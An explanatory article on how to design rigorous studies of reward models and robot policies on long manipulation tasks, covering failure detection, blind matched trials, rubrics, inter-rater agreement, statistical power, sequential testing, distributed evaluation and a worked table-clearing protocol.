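A model that recognises failure during an attempt could show where the attempt went wrong. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains such a detector using only a success or failure label for each whole attempt. A separate network predicts how the robot's next actions will change the scene, and the detector uses the sequence of predictions to compute a failure score at every step. The detector raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold calibrated on successful attempts.

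The table gives the ROC-AUC for separating failed attempts from successful ones. The average length covers successful attempts only in the simulated benchmarks.

| Test | Average steps | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, simulated tabletop tasks | 253 | 0.89 |
| ManiSkill-Long, simulated stacking and packing | 1,484 | 0.84 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, simulated household tasks | 8,557 | 0.76 |
| Real arms, four combinations of robot and policy | about 1,175 | 0.79 to 0.93 |

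Detection gets worse as the simulated tasks get longer, but the robots, policies and scenes also differ. On BEHAVIOR-1K, the best earlier method reached 0.72.

These figures don't measure whether the detector finds the start of a failure. Each attempt's score is the highest value at any step, so an alarm at the last moment counts as much as one at the first mistake. Failed attempts may also run until the time limit, in which case a score that simply rises with time would separate some failures from successes. To test the timing, people would have to mark when each failure began.

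The detector's performance also depends on which policy produced its training data. It reached 0.94 on rollouts by ACT, a simpler policy, after training on rollouts by π₀.₅. It reached only 0.56, barely better than chance, when trained on ACT's rollouts and tested on those of π₀.₅. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because π₀.₅ can recover from mistakes. When told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, it may miss the lion, take the banana and go back for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT's rollouts may classify such a recovery as a failure.

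The researchers tested Foresight only on recorded attempts and never used its score as a reward. If they had, a version trained on the early policy's attempts might have penalised the first successful recoveries, just when rewarding them would most help the policy learn to repeat them.

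## How to design a study of reward models on long robot tasks

A policy that learns from a reward model can fail because the reward is wrong, because the learning algorithm didn't optimise it well, or because the person giving feedback began to judge differently. These causes can all produce the same success rate. To tell them apart, a study needs several training conditions, or arms, that differ only in where the reward comes from.

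| Arm | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Frozen reward | A reward model fitted to labels that people gave before policy training |
| Updated reward | The same kind of model, refitted at fixed points to new labels on the policy's latest attempts |
| Human-given reward | A person who scores every attempt, with no reward model |
| Ground-truth reward | The simulator's own reward (simulation only) |

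All arms of the study should start from the same policy and get the same number of attempts and the same amount of labelling time. Otherwise the updated reward may look better only because people labelled more recordings for it. Testing the starting policy without further training also helps, since training on a bad reward can make a policy worse.

If the human-given reward produces a good policy and the frozen reward doesn't, the algorithm and the budget were adequate, so the frozen reward is the likely cause. Researchers can confirm this as Tien and colleagues did, by checking whether the frozen reward gives the failing policy a higher return than the good one. If the human-given reward also fails, the problem may be the person's scores or the learning. The ground-truth arm helps decide between them because its scores contain no human error. The person should score each stage of the task,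 not only final success. Otherwise the learned reward could produce a better policy just because it gives more detailed feedback.

The updated and frozen arms can differ because the later labels cover newer behaviour or because the reward keeps changing while the policy trains. To separate these causes, researchers can freeze the last version of the updated reward and train a new policy on it from the same starting point, much as Ibarz and colleagues did with Atari games. If the new policy does well, better coverage is enough to explain the gap. In either case, updates should come at set times. In RoboLongR, for example, Chen and colleagues keep the reward fixed while the policy collects and learns from a batch of experience, and correct it only between batches.

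To check whether the person's feedback changed, which none of these arms shows, researchers can mix the same ten recordings into the labelling sessions at the start, middle and end of training. Because the recordings stay the same, a change in their scores means that the person's judgements have changed. To find out how much of that change comes from practice or fatigue, researchers can have other people label the same recordings on the same days without seeing the robot learn.

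### Matched starts, random order and blind judging

The objects' starting positions can affect the success rate more than the difference between two policies does. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) describes two policies that each tried to fold a shirt 25 times, five times from each of five starting arrangements. Policy A succeeded 18 times and policy B 20 times. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so from the other two A succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and B in 5 of 10. If someone had tested A only on the three easy arrangements and B only on the two hard ones, A would have scored 100% and B 50%, even though B did slightly better across all five.

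Changes to the room also affect results. Policy A had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four of these arrangements, but after a reorganisation of the lab, it failed in all 8 new attempts. A team that tested one reward before the reorganisation and another after it would have blamed the second reward for the drop.

The remedy is to test all arms of the study side by side. The LBM team at Toyota Research Institute grouped hardware trials into bundles, each with one trial of every policy, in random order, from the same starting arrangement (*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, 2025). The operator laid a picture of the wanted scene over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched, without knowing which policy would run next. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also advise against letting the people who recorded the demonstrations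 run the tests, because those people know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

Tests in a single scene can mislead. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) compared two estimates of a simulated user's preferences in a route-planning problem. With one goal location, the estimates led to regrets of 0.08 and 0.52. With another, the regrets were 0.17 and 0, so their ranking reversed. In randomly generated problems, the correlation between an estimate's performance in one scene and in another averaged 0.44 for a mobile robot, 0.48 for a driving task and 0.80 for an arm serving drinks. A study should therefore include some scene arrangements that the policy was not trained on.

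### Scoring stages, interventions and resets

Even a short task needs a written definition of success. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Of the three researchers who watched, two counted this as a failure and one as a success. The paper recommends that the designer of the behaviour write the criteria in advance and that somebody else apply them, because this exposes gaps in the wording.

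For a long task, the judge also needs a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about each stage. In a pancake task with two robot arms, one policy succeeded in 4 of 23 attempts. The rubric showed that the policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but usually failed when it tried to lift the pancake off the surface.

The best way to turn the answers into a score depends on the task. The LBM team divided the number of milestones reached by the total. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues counted a milestone in their simulated failures only if the robot had reached all the earlier ones. A robot that opens and closes a drawer without putting the block inside gets two thirds under the simple count and one third under the ordered count. The ordered count is better here, but if some stages can come in any order, the rubric has to state which stages depend on which.

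Judges make mistakes, so a second group should score some of the same recordings. The LBM team rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts. Verdicts on success differed in 2.31% of cases and answers to rubric questions in 6.25%. At the 6.25% rate, about a third of attempts at a six-stage task with one question per stage would contain at least one disagreement, if disagreements were independent.

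Raw agreement can look high merely because one answer is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Two judges who each label 90% of attempts as failures at random will agree 82% of the time. If two judges who also label 90% as failures, but by watching the attempts, agree 92% of the time, kappa is only 0.56.

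The operator should also record every intervention and its reason. If a policy completes 14 of 20 attempts alone and 4 more with help, its success rate is 70%, not 90%. The rules for intervening should be in writing so that the supervisor applies them consistently. The operator should also count and time resets. When Zhou and colleagues collected data for TOTO, failed pours needed more cleanup than successful ones, so the same number of attempts can take different amounts of time.

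### How many trials a comparison needs

The rewards adapted by Thiruvenkadam and colleagues led to average success rates between 60% and 73.3%. If these were the true rates for two rewards, the number of independent trials per arm needed to tell them apart would be

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.240+0.196)}{0.0178}\approx 190.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, to 80%.

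| True success rates | Trials per arm for 80% power | Power with 20 trials per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | about 350 | 10% |
| 60% and 73.3% | about 190 | 15% |
| 60% and 80% | about 80 | 29% |
| 60% and 90% | about 30 | 65% |

With 20 trials per condition, an observed gap has to be about 29 percentage points to be statistically significant. A study of this size will usually miss a true gap of 13 points, and if it does find a significant gap, it will overstate the size. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that work on robot hands still typically uses 10 to 20 real trials per condition and gives no confidence intervals. The survey proposes that every evaluation should include at least the number of successes and trials, the results for each task, the progress rubric and the method for estimating uncertainty.

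Testing both policies from the same starting arrangements reduces the number of trials needed if the analysis accounts for the pairing. Some arrangements are hard for every policy, so the outcomes of two policies from the same start tend to agree. If the correlation between paired outcomes is 0.4, about 115 paired trials per arm give the same statistical power as 190 unpaired ones.

### Training runs, people and tasks

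These numbers assume independent trials, but 190 trials of one trained policy are not independent evidence about the reward used to train it. Retraining with a different random seed might produce a much better or worse policy, and more trials of the first policy would not show that variation.

Suppose the true success rates of policies that learned from the same reward have a standard deviation σ of 10 percentage points. With *R* training runs and *m* trials of each policy, the standard error of an arm's average is

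$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R}+\frac{p(1-p)-\sigma^2}{R\,m}}.$$

At an average success rate of 60%, spreading 190 trials evenly across ten training runs instead of using one run reduces the standard error from 10.6 to 4.7 percentage points. Detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 73.3% with 80% power would take about 18 runs per condition, with 20 trials each. Even with unlimited trials of each policy, it would take at least nine runs per condition.

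The 10 points are an assumption, because few robot studies measure this variation. The LBM team ran 50 hardware trials per policy and task, and they note that their uncertainty estimates leave out the randomness of training. TOTO's protocol and RoboLongR's simulations both use three training seeds per method. Three seeds are better than one, but a standard deviation estimated from three runs has a 95% interval from about half the estimate to six times it.

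Trials can also share a task or a person. A common way to handle this is a regression with a separate term for each:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})}=\mu+\alpha_{\text{arm}}+b_{\text{task}}+c_{\text{person}}+d_{\text{run}}$$

The term *b* accounts for the difficulty of a task, *c* for the effect of the person whose labels shaped the reward, and *d* for random variation between training runs. Without *d*, the analysis treats trials from the same training run as independent and understates the uncertainty. If the conclusion should hold for new people and new tasks, the statistical model must also let the effect of the study arm vary between people and between tasks. Even a thousand trials with two participants provide little evidence about other people.

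Ideally, each participant gives labels for every arm. A strict participant is then strict in all of them, so differences between arms in that person's labels are easier to interpret. The order of the arms should vary, because someone who has just watched a good policy may judge the next one more harshly.

### Stopping early without extra false positives

Robot time is expensive, so researchers want to stop a study once the answer is clear. But repeating an ordinary significance test as results arrive makes false positives more likely. If two policies are equally good and researchers apply a 5% test after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. With ten batches, it is about 19%.

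*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called STEP that allows a decision after every pair of trials. The researcher first sets the largest acceptable chance of a false positive and the maximum number of pairs. STEP divides the allowed error evenly among the pairs, so a limit of 5% and a maximum of 500 pairs leave 0.01% for each pair. A program calculates how likely each possible count of successes is if the policies are equally good, then marks as many counts as possible as stopping points without exceeding the error allowed so far.

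| Comparison | Success rates | Planned maximum per policy | Trials per policy before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, short and long training | 56% and 92% | 50 to 500 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 to 500 | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

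If the true rates in the two carrot comparisons matched the observed ones, a confident decision would need up to about 500 trials per policy. The lack of a decision does not show that the policies are equally good.

STEP works only with success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial credit with a test called N-SCORE. It starts with an evidence value *X* of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

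$$X_{\text{new}}=X_{\text{old}}\,\big[1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\big]$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. With ξ = 0.5, scores of 0.8 and 0.5 multiply *X* by 1.15. If the new policy is no better on average, *X* is not expected to grow, and the researcher can stop when it reaches 20 with a false positive rate of at most 5%. On existing evaluation data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that use only success or failure.

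If a partial-credit rubric uses the same stages as the learned reward, a policy that stays just short of completing the task can score well on both. Studies of reward models should therefore keep full success as the main outcome, or at least report it next to the rubric score.

Both tests also assume independent trials, so in their usual form they compare two trained policies, not two rewards. To compare rewards, one could enter the average score of each training run into N-SCORE. But even if one reward led by exactly 0.2 in every pair of runs, *X* would need 17 pairs to pass 20, since 1.2¹⁶ is 18.5 and 1.2¹⁷ is 22.2. When each run takes hours, testing the data at a few planned points is more practical. Allowing a 1% chance of error in a test halfway through and 4% in a test at the end keeps the total at or below 5%.

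The number of pairwise comparisons grows from 6 with four arms to 28 with eight. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of pairs, which for four arms raises the required number of trials by about half. *AnyRank* (2026) presents a sequential method for ranking several policies that avoids much of this increase. A small study can also limit the increase by naming one main comparison in advance.

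### RoboArena's distributed comparisons

Results from one laboratory may not hold in others. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads evaluation across seven universities that own the same type of Franka arm. A central server gives each evaluator two randomly chosen policies without identifying them. The evaluator sets up any scene, writes any instruction, and runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starts. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and states which was better and why.

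Because evaluators choose their own tasks, some comparisons are much more informative than others. RoboArena's ranking model therefore sorts the comparisons into groups of tasks, which it infers from the preferences alone:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\big[1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\big]$$

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A policy has general ability θ and a particular strength ψ on group *t*. Group *t* has difficulty τ and makes up a share ν of all tasks. Suppose policy A has a general ability of 1, policy B has 0, and neither has particular strengths. On tasks of difficulty 0.5, A beats B with probability 0.39 and loses with probability 0.14. On very easy tasks, with a difficulty of −3, these probabilities fall to 0.05 and 0.02 because both policies nearly always succeed.

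Atreya and colleagues collected 612 paired comparisons of seven policies for RoboArena. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 rollouts. The policies' average progress scores across these rollouts gave a reference ranking. The ranking from paired comparisons matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. This result somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference came from the same tasks and evaluators as the paired comparisons.

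Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more confidently. This is a good reason to collect both progress scores and preferences in a study of reward models, since a reward model may affect how the robot moves as well as whether it finishes.

RoboArena is better suited to the final test than to training. A study could train its policies in one place and then send them to other laboratories for blind comparison. However, *RoboColosseum* (2026) points out that RoboArena's free choice of tasks makes it hard to change one factor at a time. The newer project also compares policies in pairs, and it can direct trials towards those whose order is still uncertain.

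### Testing in simulators and learned worlds

Simulated trials require few resources, but their results match hardware results better on some tasks than on others. The LBM team tested three familiar tasks in a simulator and on a real robot. On two of them, turning a mug upright and putting a kiwi in the centre of a table, every policy did better on the real robot. For the mug, this was probably because the simulator stopped attempts at a fixed time, while the human operator let the real ones continue. When the researchers cut the real recordings off at the same time, the success rate was similarly low. They found no explanation for the difference on the kiwi task.

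One of the study's comparisons also came out differently in simulation than on the real robot. Across the familiar tasks under ordinary conditions, a policy with broad training but no extra training on the individual task was statistically indistinguishable from single-task policies in simulation, but worse than them on the real robot.

Some researchers replace the simulator with a learned world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action. *Beyond Binary Success* calls both simulators and world models promising but warns that the gap between them and reality makes rigorous comparisons difficult. A world model trained on few failures may also predict a success that would not happen, and a reward model that scores the predicted video will then reward the mistake.

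A study can measure the agreement between simulation and hardware by running some of its policies from the same starts in both. If the outcomes agree start by start, simulation can replace part of the hardware work. Many simulated trials give a policy's average outcome in the simulator, and the matched real trials correct that average. With the best weighting, the number of real trials needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number by 9%, 0.5 by 25%, and 0.8 by 64%. The study should also check in simulation that the task is learnable. If a policy trained with the ground-truth reward fails there, testing learned rewards on hardware will not be informative.

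### Relabelling recordings as the policy changes

Researchers usually measure offline accuracy once, on recordings made before training or by other policies. They can instead measure it repeatedly on the behaviour that the reward produces. This takes no extra robot time, because the robot already records its training attempts. At several points in training, the researchers draw a random sample of recent attempts, have people label them without knowing which arm of the study they came from, and score the sample with every reward model being studied.

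Pairwise accuracy is a suitable measure when computed as Tian and colleagues did, using only pairs of attempts at the same task with different human scores.

In the invented example below, both rewards start with nearly the same accuracy. Only the later samples show that the frozen reward no longer suits the policy.

| Source of recordings | Frozen reward | Updated reward | Agreement between two people |
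|---|---|---|---|
| Early training | 86% | 85% | 94% |
| Middle of training | 75% | 84% | 92% |
| Late training | 58% | 81% | 89% |

The last column is necessary because late attempts may be harder to tell apart. Late attempts also tie more often. If nine of ten succeed fully, only 9 of the 45 pairs have different scores, so the accuracy estimate is less certain.

A reward's test sample must exclude recordings that people labelled to update that reward. Researchers should also score each batch of attempts with the version of the reward in use at the time, since that version shaped what the policy learned. With several measurements per run, they can then see whether offline accuracy falls before the success rate does, and whether this happens in most runs or only one.

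A random sample of 10 attempts will usually miss an exploit that appears in 5% of all attempts, so labelling the attempts with the highest learned reward, where exploits are most likely, is also useful. Results for these high-reward attempts belong in a separate column because including them would distort an estimate of average accuracy.

### A worked illustration: clearing a table

The protocol below is a worked illustration. Nobody has run it, and its times and its variation between training runs are assumptions.

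The robot has to open a drawer, pick up a spoon, put it in the drawer, close the drawer, pick up a cloth, and wipe a chalk mark off the table. An attempt lasts up to two minutes and a reset takes one. The main question is whether the robot completes all six steps more often with an updated reward than with a frozen one.

To prepare, the researchers first train ten policies in simulation with the ground-truth reward. They continue only if most of these policies learn all six stages within 100 attempts. The starting policy then makes 200 attempts on the real robot arm. The recordings of these attempts are warm-up data for the policies in every arm of the study and also supply the early labels.

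**Arms and labels.** Each of twelve participants labels one training run in each of the three arms. Two participants follow each of the six possible orders of the arms. Every run has 100 attempts. Participants watch recordings at double speed and spend about a minute on each. In the human-given arm, they do this during the reset.

| | Frozen reward | Updated reward | Human-given reward |
|---|---|---|---|
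| Labels before training | 100 early recordings | 55 early recordings | None |
| Labels during training | None | 15 after each of attempts 25, 50 and 75 | All 100 attempts |
| Repeated recordings | 10, judged at the start, middle and end | The same | The same |
| Labelling time per run | 130 minutes | 130 minutes | 130 minutes |

For relabelling, the researchers set aside 10 random attempts from each batch of 25 in every run, before choosing any for updates. Independent judges score these 1,440 recordings with the six-stage rubric, and all saved reward models score them too.

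**Final test.** After a participant's three runs, the operator tests the last policy from each run and the starting policy in 20 bundles of four trials. Ten of the starting arrangements resemble those in training and ten are new. The order within each bundle is random, and neither the operator nor the judges know which policy is running. One judge scores all the videos, and a second judge scores a random quarter of them. A trial is a full success if the robot completes all six stages in a valid order without help.

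For each participant, the researchers subtract the success rate of the frozen arm from that of the updated arm, then run a t-test on these differences. The unit of analysis is therefore the participant, not the trial. The study stops after six participants if the p-value is below 0.01. Otherwise it continues to twelve and uses a threshold of 0.04. If success rates vary between training runs by 10 points, the full study has about an 85% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70%. It would detect a difference between 60% and 73.3% only about half the time, even with 240 test trials per arm. With rates of 40% and 80%, it would stop after six participants about three times in four.

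Every arm of the study has the same limits on robot speed and force. The operator stops the robot if it exceeds the force limit, leaves the marked area or is about to drop something on the floor. A stopped attempt counts as a failure but keeps credit for completed stages. After three stops within ten attempts, the run is paused until two people have reviewed the videos. If they end the run, its latest policy still goes into the analysis, because leaving it out would favour rewards that cause dangerous behaviour. Before the blind test, a trained operator tries each policy briefly with a hand on the stop button, as RoboArena does with new submissions. If a policy is too dangerous to test, all its trials count as failures.

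**Robot time.** Training takes up most of the hours:

| Work | Attempts | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Early recordings | 200 | 10 |
| Training, 36 runs | 3,600 | 180 |
| Final tests | 960 | 48 |
| Faults, calibration and safety checks (15%) | – | 36 |
| Total | 4,760 | 274 |

At six hours a day, one arm would need about 46 working days, or 24 if the study stops after six participants. Participants would spend 78 hours on labels, and the judges about 50.
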